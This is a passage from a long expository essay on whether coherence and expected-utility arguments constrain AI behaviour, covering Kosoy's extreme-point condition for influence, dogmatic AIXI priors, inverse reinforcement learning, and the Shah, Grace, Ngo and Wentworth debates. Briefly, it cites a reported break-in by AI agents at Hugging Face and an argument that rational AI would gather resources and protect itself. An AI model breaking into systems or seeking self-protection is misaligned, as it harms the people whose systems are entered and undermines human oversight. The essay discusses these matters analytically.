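Each policy's expected utility is the sum of a term for red and a term for green. Together, the two steady policies use the terms for L after red, L after green, R after red and R after green. The two switching policies together use the same four terms, so both pairs have the same total expected utility. Therefore, no utility function can rank both steady policies above both switching ones.

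*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* includes a similar case with two states and two actions. There are four deterministic policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. Counting each ranking and its reverse as one leaves 12, and only six of those fit any reward function on states and actions. Yet each of the four policies comes first in some ranking that fits.

A complete ranking can therefore violate expected utility even when the outcomes are full histories, but selecting a single deterministic policy from the available set is always consistent with maximizing expected utility over those histories.

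### How many policies pass

Every deterministic policy passes, and the number of them grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a policy needs one instruction for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. A two-step process therefore needs three instructions, and since each can name either action, there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. Three steps need seven instructions, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies, and ten steps need 1,023, which gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

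*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) describes a deterministic policy as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. A system with |*A*| actions and |*O*| observations has |*A*| raised to the power (|*O*|ⁿ − 1)/(|*O*| − 1) policy trees for *n* steps. Each extra step adds a level to the tree, so the number of possible trees grows quickly.

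The number of policies is even larger if a policy's instructions can depend on the system's own past actions as well as its observations. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) counts policies this way, and its formula gives 32 policies for two steps instead of 8. But the extra instructions cover situations the system never reaches, such as what to do after pressing R when the policy always starts with L. If both observations are always possible, the 32 policies produce only eight different lotteries, with four policies producing each one.

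Utility functions can distinguish so many policies because each policy fits a different set of histories. Over ten steps there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories, and each policy fits 1,024 of them, one for every sequence of ten observations.

Two policies that differ only in their last action after one particular sequence of nine observations have 1,022 histories in common. If the observations are like tosses of a fair coin, that sequence has probability 1/512, and the contrived function for one of the policies separates the two policies by only 1/524,288. This is enough to satisfy the extreme-point condition, which sets no minimum margin.

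### The button machine with the presses recorded

In the original button machine, without the lamp, LR and RR fail if the outcome is only the light. If the outcome is the full history, all four policies pass.

The policy LR yields the histories "L, R, on" and "L, R, off" with probability 0.5 each. The other three policies never produce either history, so no mixture of them can produce LR's lottery. The same reasoning applies to each of the other three.

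The contrived functions give the following expected utilities, with 1/2 for matching the first press and 1/4 for matching the second.

| Policy the system follows | Function for LL | Function for LR | Function for RL | Function for RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| LR | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| RL | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| RR | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Each function is highest when the system follows the policy the function was built for. The calculation doesn't use the light's probabilities, so cutting the machine's wires wouldn't change any number in the table.

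In this machine, a utility function can produce any ranking of the four policies because no two of them share a history. We could assign a utility of 4 to both histories that begin with L, R and a utility of 3 to both that begin with R, R, and so on in any order. Rankings are restricted in the lamp machine only because policies there can share histories.

### The same result without time

Kosoy raised the problem for systems that act repeatedly, but repetition isn't the cause. It can arise in a single choice.

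Of the four lotteries *m*, *n*, *h* and *k* over the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, *h* failed the condition because it is half *m* and half *n*. If the outcome also records which lottery the system chose, then "*a*, after choosing *h*" and "*a*, after choosing *m*" are different outcomes. A coin toss between *m* and *n* never leads to "*a*, after choosing *h*", so *h* is no longer a mixture of the other lotteries, and it passes. A utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome labelled *h* and 0 to the rest makes *h* the only maximiser.

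We have added a label that the system controls completely, but the system has gained no power over *a*, *b* or *c*. We could add such a label to any set of options, even one in which every option leads to the same result. For example, a choice between two identical sealed envelopes would become a choice between two extreme points if the outcome included which envelope the system took.

Writing a choice into its own outcome looks artificial when the agent chooses only once. The label is easier to overlook in a sequential process because the natural record to keep is a history of actions and observations, which already includes the agent's choices.

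Kosoy concluded that her formal condition didn't capture influence well enough. She argued that a system that influences only its own outputs isn't truly influential. Because she was concerned with risk, she needed to describe systems that influence the world at large, including places relatively far from the system.

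## Earlier forms of the problem and the dispute over what it shows

Before Kosoy's condition, researchers in machine learning had found several standards that looked demanding but that every policy could meet. Expected utility depends on utilities and probabilities, and we can rig either one. If all outcomes have the same utility, every policy ties for best. If we choose the probabilities to suit a policy, an agent that believes them will follow it. Kosoy's requirements rule out both tricks, but they still allow a utility function that rewards the policy itself.

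### When every outcome is worth the same

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward that the behaviour serves. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the paper's simplest setting, the reward depends only on the system's current state. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from there on if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less. The policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to states with a higher average value.

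A reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility function does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out zero reward as an explanation of an agent's behavior. An observer could also make the opposite mistake and attribute a goal to a system with no preferences among outcomes, because it might act exactly as a system with that goal would.

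Ng and Russell suggested looking for a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the others. Kosoy requires only that a single lottery be best, by any margin, which rules out ties. In the button machine with only the light as the outcome, this requirement excludes LR, because LR is optimal only when "on" and "off" are equally good.

Ruling out ties still leaves many reward functions to choose from. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a policy can be optimal for infinitely many reward functions, the most trivial of which is always zero.

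### Beliefs that make any policy best

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, varied the agent's beliefs instead of its rewards. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every computable environment. It learns from what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Many different priors fit this description, and Leike and Hutter showed that the choice between them can determine everything AIXI does.

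To make AIXI follow a given computable policy π, the construction starts with any of these priors and adds an environment that punishes departures from π. As long as the agent follows π, this environment behaves as the original prior predicts. After the first departure, it gives zero reward forever. The new prior puts nearly all its weight on the punishing environment, say 1/1.01, and the remaining 0.01/1.01 on the original prior.

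Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from π is worth at most 0.01/1.01, which is slightly less than 0.01. As long as the agent expects π to yield more than 0.01, following π is the only best action. The agent never discovers its mistake, because both hypotheses make the same predictions while it follows π, and so no observation can shift weight between them. Leike and Hutter call such a prior "dogmatic".

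Suppose, for example, that a player of the button machine wants the light on. The player is 90% sure that only LR can turn it on, and assigns the other 10% to the machine's true probabilities. LR has a 0.5 chance of success under either hypothesis, while RL's chance, averaged over both, is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. So the player presses LR every time, sees the light come on about half the time, as expected, and never learns that RL would have done better.

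The same method undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had suggested scoring a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by one of these priors. Leike and Hutter found that a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior, while AIXI scores close to zero under another. The second prior puts most of its weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's usual first action and full reward forever after any other.

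Beliefs can also produce ties between policies. In the button machine, suppose a hidden coin toss decides, separately for each press, whether L and R swap places. Whatever the player presses, each of the four pairs reaches the machine with probability 1/4. The light then comes on with probability (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5, so all four policies are equally good. Leike and Hutter built a prior with this effect for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. They considered it unnatural, partly because it stops working if the agent's lifetime gets longer.

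One response is to drop the prior and compare policies in each environment separately. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI-type agents are Pareto optimal and treated this property as necessary for optimality. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones.

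Their proof supposes that some rival policy improves on π, so the two must at some point act differently after the same history. One of the computable environments reproduces the observations up to that point, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes π's action and none if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to policies that randomise and notes that a much smaller class of environments would be enough. Wald's statistician faced a similar test, but the list of possible distributions was limited, so some rules failed.

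Kosoy avoids these problems by holding the environment fixed. The player with the dogmatic belief still selects LR, and the light still comes on with probability 0.5. This is an even mixture of what LL and RL produce, so the player fails the condition whatever they believe. LR would be the best policy on some other machine, but that doesn't change the result. But nobody can apply the condition without knowing the environment's true probabilities.

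The contrived utility function works much like the dogmatic prior, except that the penalty for departing from π is in the utilities instead of the probabilities. Fixing the environment does not affect this penalty.

### Utility functions that contain the agent

Dewey (2011) encountered this problem in *Learning What to Value* while comparing agents that maximise a reward signal with observation-utility maximisers, which have a utility function over their whole history of actions and observations. Dewey had identified a characteristic pattern of behaviour in the reward maximisers and wanted to do the same for the observation-utility maximisers, but this was impossible because any agent can be written as one. The proof uses the all-or-nothing version of the contrived utility function.

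A critic in an online discussion doubted that a utility function could describe an agent with circular preferences. Suppose an agent faces one of three choices with equal probability: A or B, B or C, or C or A. It takes A from the first pair, B from the second and C from the third. Utilities assigned only to A, B and C can't explain these choices, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A. Utilities assigned to outcomes such as "A, when the alternative was B" can. The critic replied that such a function simply contains the agent's decision procedure, including any mistakes in it.

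The extreme-point condition leads to the same two results. If the outcome is only the item, the circular agent gets A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C gets A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The circular agent's lottery is the average of the lotteries produced by the six possible rankings, so the circular agent fails the condition. If the outcome also includes which pair was on offer, all eight ways of choosing satisfy it.

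The construction also works for things that aren't agents. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez applies it to every object in the universe, using a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of what the object does and 0 to any others.

### The mother's coin

Economists and philosophers knew the problem as a question about how finely to distinguish outcomes. In a 1989 example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to either. If the outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", her preference violates expected utility theory, because under the theory a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both.

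Machina also considered what happens after the toss. Suppose Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss because their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. Their mother refuses, since he has already had his chance. Her preferences depend on the earlier risk, and they look sensible.

We can reconcile the mother's preferences with expected utility, as with Allais's puzzle, by dividing the outcomes more finely, so that "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because her mother picked her" count as different outcomes.

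The philosopher John Broome proposed allowing such a division only if it is rational to prefer one of the resulting outcomes to the other. A parent has reason to care about fairness, so the rule permits the mother's preference. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer one random order of twitches to another, so the robot's favoured run counts as the same outcome as many others, and its utility function can't rank that run above them. The axioms of expected utility then rule out some preferences again, but only because someone has already decided which preferences are rational.

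Broome's rule seems to me to be a good answer about rationality and a poor one about influence.

A machine that rearranged every grain of sand in a desert would have a large effect, even if nobody had reason to prefer the new pattern to the old one. Conversely, the mother has a rational preference, but she gives up control over which child gets the treat when she tosses the coin.

### Piper and the theory that explains everything

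Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, asks whether utility theory could explain all human action without becoming empty. In the version Piper examines, a rational person ranks all their ends in a consistent order of priority. That seems to rule out some behavior, since people do pursue ends that interfere with ends they consider more important. A gambling addict, for example, may put winning the lottery first and lose the money needed for everything else.

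Suppose that someone ranks their goals and then pursues one that conflicts with the ranking. We could call this irrational, as Piper thinks a utility theorist should. But the action is also evidence that the person's priorities have changed, and for economists who define preferences by choices, it is conclusive evidence. If we infer a new ranking from the action, the ranking will fit it, as it would have fit any other action we inferred it from. We could instead deny that the person was acting, but then the theory fits every action only because we don't count the exceptions as actions.

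In the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper gives the example of Sylvester, who could be a dentist or a poet. He decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier. He then finds himself writing poems, going to readings and neglecting his practice, and he regrets the money he is losing. Writing poetry is clearly an action. It is also odd to claim that his priorities have changed, because he ordered them by what would make him happiest and knows that he is giving up happiness.

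Piper objects to the theory's claim to cover everything, not to its use in market economics. The same objection applies to the contrived utility function, since using it means taking whatever a system does as proof of what the system values. Sylvester's regret is evidence of his values separate from what he does, but a machine's behaviour may be the only evidence we have.

### What Shah was arguing against

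The VNM axioms alone don't imply that a system will be dangerous. Shah made this point in response to an argument he had often heard in discussions of AI risk. According to that argument, a superintelligent system will follow the principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the axioms. It can therefore be described as maximising expected utility, which supposedly means it will gather resources, protect itself and end up killing everyone. But the twitching robot also maximises expected utility, and it does none of those things.

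In a reply to Grace, Shah accepted a narrower argument. He agreed that the conclusion follows if we assume that the system cares about things and that these are probably fairly simple. But assuming that the system cares about things already assumes that it has goals. Shah thought this was a reasonable assumption for many systems, but was unsure whether it held for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

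He also pointed out that an argument for danger from AI should work in a universe without chance, where the axioms about gambles constrain little. Kosoy's condition constrains even less there. If nothing is random, every deterministic policy leads to one certain outcome, which is never a mixture of others. Every deterministic policy therefore satisfies the condition, even if the outcomes don't include the system's actions.

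Kosoy reviewed Shah's essay before she wrote her own note. She agreed that the claim about expected utility is vacuous without further constraints, but she thought Yudkowsky, whose writing Shah had cited, meant only that an agent with goals must maximise expected utility. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. She also doubted that they could do without goal-directed systems, because defending against dangerous AI might require long-term planning.

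### The traveller who goes in a circle

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah but thought the result depended on what an agent's preferences are about. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about states, such as being in a particular city, they are circular, and the traveller has wasted $150. If they are about trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions, the traveller may enjoy round trips. Grace makes the same point with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

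Any behaviour is coherent if preferences can be about trajectories. One response is to allow only preferences about states, but Ngo objected that this would exclude some reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from a single state of the world whether this had happened, because records can be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song. Playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest would not achieve this goal.

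Even if preferences are restricted to states, the traveller's choices may not prove that their preferences are circular. By the time they get back to San Francisco, they are older and remember the trip, so strictly speaking they haven't returned to the same state. We would normally ignore such small differences, but the axioms don't specify which differences are small enough to ignore. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk openly about goal-directedness, even though that idea is partly subjective.

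For influence, whether an outcome extends beyond the system matters more than whether it is a state or a trajectory. Keeping a book in circulation for a thousand years would take enormous influence, which a definition based only on the final state would miss. The order in which a robot twitched is also a fact about a trajectory, but it concerns only the robot. John Wentworth's reply to Shah discusses this difference between near and distant effects.

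### Differences that somebody cares about

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, suggested a way to define utility over trajectories while ignoring some of their details. Two trajectories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. An optimisation process is anything that pushes the world towards some results and away from others, such as a person, a company or a training algorithm. Nobody is likely to care exactly how a robot twitches, so two random sequences of twitches belong to the same outcome. No utility function can then prefer one to the other, which rules out the robot's contrived function.

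Shah had anticipated this kind of reply. He agreed that nobody would build a system with such a strange utility function, but argued that this follows from facts about the people who build AI, not from the axioms. He thought coherence arguments add very little once we rely on facts about which goals people will give their systems.

That objection is serious for an argument from a theorem to a prediction. It has less force against a definition of influence, because whether a system changes anything people care about was always an empirical question. Dai's outcomes also deal sensibly with the burglar who tosses a coin to choose a door. If nobody cares which door the burglar uses, the toss doesn't affect the outcome, so the burglar no longer fails because of it.

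The difficulty is that the system may itself be an optimisation process. If we count the twitching robot as one because it maximises its contrived function, then something does care about the order of its twitches, and any policy can again satisfy the definition. To prevent this, we need to know which things are optimisation processes before we apply the definition. We could instead exclude the system under test and consider only what others care about, but then a machine that moved huge amounts of sand in a desert nobody cared about would count as having no influence.

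### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepted that any behaviour could be coherent, but denied that this makes coherence uninformative. An argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether a system is coherent also depends on its internal preferences, not only on those an observer could attribute to it from its actions.

In her example, two parked cars each have a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

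A system can conflict with itself in a similar way. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. We could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence, but if the program actually values money and better memberships and merely weighs them inconsistently, both the program and the people who made it have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

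Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, because inconsistency wastes effort. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places won't get far toward either. She also thinks a system that removes its inconsistencies will usually end up with a tidier version of its old preferences, and will rarely start to care about an exact sequence of twitches. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle.

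Ngo replied that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which are related to health and which we could prove theorems about, but which a surgeon couldn't use to design an artificial liver. Grace and Shah came closer to agreement. Both thought that a system with some weak drive towards certain results could come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any such drive. Grace then wrote a summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Shah approved.

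Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, arguing that grading an AI on its results during training would penalise paying for swaps around a circle, even though some utility function over histories favours doing so. He cited the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that training doesn't produce such odd preferences. Critics answered that this supplies the premise Shah said was missing, since it is the training and not the theorem that makes results matter to the system.

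Grace's point about wasted effort is the part of this dispute closest to Kosoy's idea. A system that works towards *a* half the time and towards *b* the other half may end up with a lottery like *h*, the even mixture of *m* and *n* that fails the extreme-point condition. But Grace starts from a system's preferences, and things without preferences, such as floods, also have influence. Her argument gives a reason to expect that some systems will become more influential, but it doesn't define influence.

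An example from the 2026 discussion separates the two. A class of teenagers plays a stock market game with pretend money. They don't care about winning and trade only to make the prices show their favourite numbers, so anyone who wanted to win could easily profit from them. One commenter replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to more consistent traders. Until then, however, the teenagers would set the prices.

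## Leaving the agent's own actions out of the outcomes

Kosoy's first repair was to leave the system's actions out of the outcomes and include only its observations. We can't write the contrived utility function directly over such outcomes, because that function has to compare each action with the one the policy prescribes. Kosoy noted that the extreme-point condition then excludes some policies. But a myopic system, which here means one that influences only what it observes straight after each action, could still pass. So she also suggested including only late observations, or some statistic of the observations.

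These changes work on the original button machine, but they can fail once it records which buttons the system pressed.

### Counting only observations

In the original machine, the system observes only the final light. LL and RL therefore pass, while LR and RR fail because 0.5 is the even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8, and no choice of utility function can make LR pass.

The same restriction matters in inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers rewards that depend only on the environment's state, not on the action. Such a reward may not exist for a given policy, and the paper proves that one exists if and only if a particular system of equations has a solution.

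We can also learn something about the environment from a policy if we know that the policy is optimal for a reward of this kind. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider environments with *n* states and *m* actions, and assume that all possible rules for moving between states are equally likely. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward function conveys exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment.

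With three states and three actions, for example, there are 3³ = 27 deterministic policies. Relabelling the actions in any one state turns one environment into another that is just as likely, so each of the 27 policies is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which one is optimal therefore conveys log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. This result can't hold for rewards that depend on the actions themselves. Under the contrived utility function, the policy it was built for is optimal in every environment, so learning that this policy is optimal conveys nothing about the environment.

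Counting more observations lets more policies pass, even if the extra observations are noise. In the version of the machine with a lamp that flashes red or green after the first press, suppose each colour comes up half the time whatever the system does. There are eight policies. If only the final light counts, two pass, the one that always plays LL and the one that always plays RL. If the lamp's colour also counts, six pass.

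One of the six policies presses L first, then L again after red or R after green. The light comes on with probability 0.2 after red and 0.5 after green, or 0.35 overall, which is a mixture of 0.2 and 0.8. But suppose that "red, then off" has utility 2, "green, then on" has utility 1 and the other two outcomes have utility 0. This policy then has an expected utility of 1.05, and no other policy has more than 0.9. Only the two policies that give the light a 0.5 probability of coming on after either colour still fail.

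This seems reasonable. The system can't influence the lamp, but it can influence whether the light matches the lamp, and it can use that influence fully or only in part.

### When the observations repeat the actions

Now replace the lamp with a screen that shows each press, "L" or "R", as soon as the system makes it. The outcomes are the two letters on the screen and the final light. They don't include the system's actions, but we can work them out from the letters. A utility function can give 1/2 if the first letter matches what a policy prescribes and 1/4 if the second does. The contrived function gave the same scores when it compared the presses themselves, so all four policies pass again.

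The twitching robot has the same loophole if its camera points at its own arm, because a utility function over camera images can reward one exact order of twitches. Joint sensors would also allow this, and many real robots have them to control their movements. For these robots, counting all observations as outcomes excludes very little.

The robot with a camera also illustrates why Kosoy worried about myopia. The robot influences what it observes, but only the picture it receives a moment later. Its action at one step doesn't affect the picture ten steps later, because by then the position of its arm depends only on its latest movement.

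### Late observations and statistics

If only the last observation counts, the letters on the screen are excluded, which leaves the final light. LL and RL pass, and LR and RR fail. The twitching robot still does fairly well because it can choose where its arm is in the last picture, but the order of its earlier twitches no longer matters.

A statistic can reveal influence that no single observation shows. Suppose the system plays the button machine twice, without the screen, and the outcome is the number of times the light comes on. If the system plays LR both times, the light comes on zero, one or two times with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. This system fails, because tossing a coin between LL and RL in the first game and playing LR in the second would give the same probabilities.

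Another system starts with LL. If the light stays off, it plays RL in the second game, and if the light comes on, it plays LL again. The light then comes on exactly once with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. This system passes because it is the only best policy if "once" is worth 1, "never" is worth 0.1 and "twice" is worth 0. I think this is the right result, since the second system uses what it sees to keep the number of times the light comes on at one, while the first system leaves that number to chance.

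But the repair fails for some statistics. Suppose the games never end and the outcome is the long-run share of games in which the light comes on. A system that always plays LR then gets a share of exactly 0.5 with certainty. No mixture of other shares can equal a certain outcome, so the system meets the condition. If the outcome were instead the number of games in which the light comes on, the system would fail the condition after any finite number of games. The condition can exclude a system only when the system's outcome is random, and averaging over endless games removes the randomness.

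### A log that lasts until the end

Suppose instead that the machine prints each press on a strip of paper, and the system's last observation is the strip together with the light. Only the last observation counts, but it includes the whole list of presses, so all four policies pass.

| What the outcome includes | Policies that pass |
|---|---|
| The final light, with nothing else to observe | LL and RL |
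| The screen's letters and the final light | All four |
| The last observation only, which is the light | LL and RL |
| The last observation only, which is the light and the printed log | All four |

The log doesn't need to be reliable. If the printer gets each letter right only 51% of the time, a system that plays LR produces the text "LR" with probability 0.51² = 0.2601. Under each of the other policies, the probability of that text is at most 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499. No mixture of those policies can reach 0.2601, so LR passes, and the same reasoning applies to the other three. Real machines constantly leave faint records like this. For example, pressing a button warms it slightly and wears its spring.

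The result is different if the system can change the log. Suppose it can overwrite the strip with any two letters before the light comes on, so the presses affect the outcome only through the light. The system now has 16 policies, one for each combination of presses and final text. For any given text, a light at 0.5 is again the even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 with that same text. So the eight policies that press LR or RR fail and the eight that press LL or RL pass, whatever they write on the strip.

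Distance in time therefore helps only if we also ignore records of the actions, or if the records don't last.

### Wentworth's theorem about final states

John Wentworth used a similar restriction to answer the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, from August 2024, considers a system that sees the complete state of its environment at each step and takes an action. The state and action determine the next state. The system's policy can depend on the time as well as the state, but utility depends only on the state at a fixed final time.

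If every final state has the same value, all policies are optimal. Wentworth sets this case aside and proves that some policies aren't optimal for any other values.

The proof works backwards from the final time. At each step before the final time, the value of a state is the highest value among the states reachable at the next step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves the system to one of those highest-value states.

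Suppose that the system could move to either A or B from two different states, and that its policy picks A in one and B in the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must each be worth at least as much as the other, so they have equal value. The value of each is also the value of the final state that the system reaches from it, so those two final states must have equal value too.

Each inconsistency of this kind forces two final states to have the same value. If these equalities connect all the final states, directly or through other states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must be equal and rank the groups by the policy's remaining choices. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives values for which the policy is optimal.

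Wentworth's example is a policy that keeps the system in its current state even though it could move to any other. The policy picks whichever state it starts in over all the others, so every state would have to be the best one. Shah's objection fails here because a utility function over final states can't reward the act of staying in the same state.

The theorem also covers approximate optimality. If a policy can fall short of the best by a small amount, an inconsistent choice between A and B means that they differ by at most that amount, rather than being exactly equal. However, the proof requires the system to see the whole state. Wentworth thinks similar results will hold for systems with partial information, but says this proof won't extend to them because an earlier state would no longer have a single value.

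### Near and far

Wentworth had to assign no value to anything before the final time, because if each step can have its own reward, we can reward whatever the policy does at that step by enough to outweigh everything that comes later, and any policy is optimal again. A commenter on the related post *coherence of caches and agents* quotes a similar claim, that for any value function, some utility function over short-term outcomes fits it.

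Wentworth argues that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over something specific, rather than over anything at all, and that the theory is most informative when that something is far from the system's decisions. He compares this with electric fields. We can create any field by placing charges wherever we like, so no field looks wrong by itself, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum with the charges elsewhere. Similarly, if a policy violates the theorem's condition, any utility function that fits the policy must mostly concern things close to the system.

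This is close to Kosoy's view that an influential system must affect more than its own outputs. It also suggests how to describe the twitching robot. A utility function fits the robot, but one that concerns only what its motors do at each moment.

Distance is harder to apply to systems that do much of their work nearby. A commenter on *coherence of caches and agents* notes that optimisers often set up a boundary and act mostly inside it. Animals regulate the conditions under their skin, companies work in their offices and factories, and people have homes. But the commenter adds that such boundaries usually exist in large part to achieve something else later. An animal that keeps warm can still look for food next week, so its long-range influence may depend on a great deal of short-range control.

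### When no two paths meet

The theorem has the same weakness as the repair that counts only late observations. Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, pointed out that it excludes nothing if the system always starts in the same state and no two paths lead to the same state. Each endpoint can then be reached by only one path, so we can explain any path by saying that the system wanted to reach its endpoint. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. The printed log has this effect, because different sequences of presses always produce different strips of paper.

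Another commenter illustrated this with two prize rooms. Someone who comes in by the front door goes to room A, and someone who comes in by the side door goes to room B, although either person could enter either room. If utility depends only on the room, this policy can be optimal only if the rooms are equally good. If the final state also includes the route, we can add 3 points for having gone straight ahead, and the best room may then depend on the door.

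In the real world, two paths probably never meet exactly, because under the basic laws of physics the complete present state of the universe fixes its past. Byrnes gives the example of a preference never to use one's little finger, which could in principle be restated as an absurdly complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same endpoint. Wentworth answered that the theorem assumes a system that sees the entire state, and no real system can see the state of every molecule.

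Byrnes also considered someone who cares about what a history ledger will contain in 2050. This person could do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody can change the ledger, Byrnes would instead describe this as a preference about the trajectory, with the ledger as a way to implement it. Similarly, in the button machine, half of the policies fail when the system can overwrite the strip of paper, and none fail when it can't.

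### Twenty-seven policies

Neither Wentworth's test nor the extreme-point condition is a stricter version of the other. Suppose there are three states, X, Y and Z. The system starts in one of them and takes one step, either moving to another state or staying where it is. A policy specifies the step to take from each state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies.

Three of the policies are constant, so each always leads to the same final state. Another 18 each lead to one of two final states, depending on the start. The remaining six, including staying put, are permutations, which lead to a different final state from each start.

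A policy passes Wentworth's test if it is optimal for some values that are not all equal. The three constant policies and the 18 that lead to exactly two final states pass, because we can assign 1 to the final states that the policy leads to and 0 to the rest. The six permutations fail, because each leads to all three states and is optimal only if those states have the same value. So 21 of the 27 policies pass.

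The extreme-point condition applies to lotteries, so let each of the three starting states have probability 1/3. If only the final state counts, a constant policy leads to one state with certainty. Every other policy gives a mixture of those three lotteries, so only the three constant policies satisfy the condition. For example, a policy that leads to X from two of the starting states and to Y from the third gives X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3.

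The difference comes from ties. If X and Y are both worth 1 and Z is worth 0, the policy that leads to X twice and Y once is optimal, but so is the policy that always leads to X. Wentworth's test allows such ties as long as the values aren't all equal, whereas Kosoy requires a single best lottery. The policy that leads to X twice and Y once keeps the system out of Z, but the random start determines whether it reaches X or Y, even though the system could have controlled that itself.

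If the system makes two moves and the policy can prescribe a different move at each step, there are 27² = 729 policies. Of these, 567 pass Wentworth's test, the same proportion as before, and 261 satisfy the extreme-point condition, because a system now has more ways to end up in one state wherever it starts. The 261 include 18 policies that fail Wentworth's test. One of them first moves the system to X from any state and then keeps it where it is. The system always ends in X, so the outcome is certain. But the policy would also have kept the system in Y or Z if it had been there, which is inconsistent by Wentworth's standard. The results differ because Wentworth's theorem also covers what the system would do in states it never reaches, while the extreme-point condition depends only on the resulting lottery.

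If the final state records the starting state, neither test excludes any policy. In the case with one move, suppose the outcome is the pair of starting and final states. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to the three pairs that fit it and 0 to the other six, which makes that policy better than all the others. All 27 policies therefore pass both tests.

### A robot that obeys a switch

The random start could also be another person's decision. In an online discussion of AI systems that accept correction, one commenter imagined a robot in a hallway with a switch. The robot should head for the right end when the switch is at R and the left end when it is at L. If someone keeps changing the switch, the robot passes the same spot in different directions. A utility function that depends only on the robot's position can't account for this, because the robot would have to keep moving to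 positions with higher utility and yet end up where it began.

Suppose an operator is equally likely to leave the switch at R or L, and the outcome is which end of the hallway the robot reaches. An obedient robot reaches each end half the time and fails the extreme-point condition. A robot that ignores the switch and always goes right satisfies it. These results fit the idea of influence quite well, because the obedient robot leaves the decision to the operator.

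However, if the outcome also includes the position of the switch, the obedient robot passes too. The robot then brings about the outcome "right when the switch is at R, left when it is at L", and no other policy does. Whether obedience counts as giving up influence therefore depends on whether we treat the operator's decision as part of the outcome. Leaving it out probably makes sense for someone who wants to identify dangerous systems, but the condition itself gives no reason to do so.

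### Does distance need a list of what matters?

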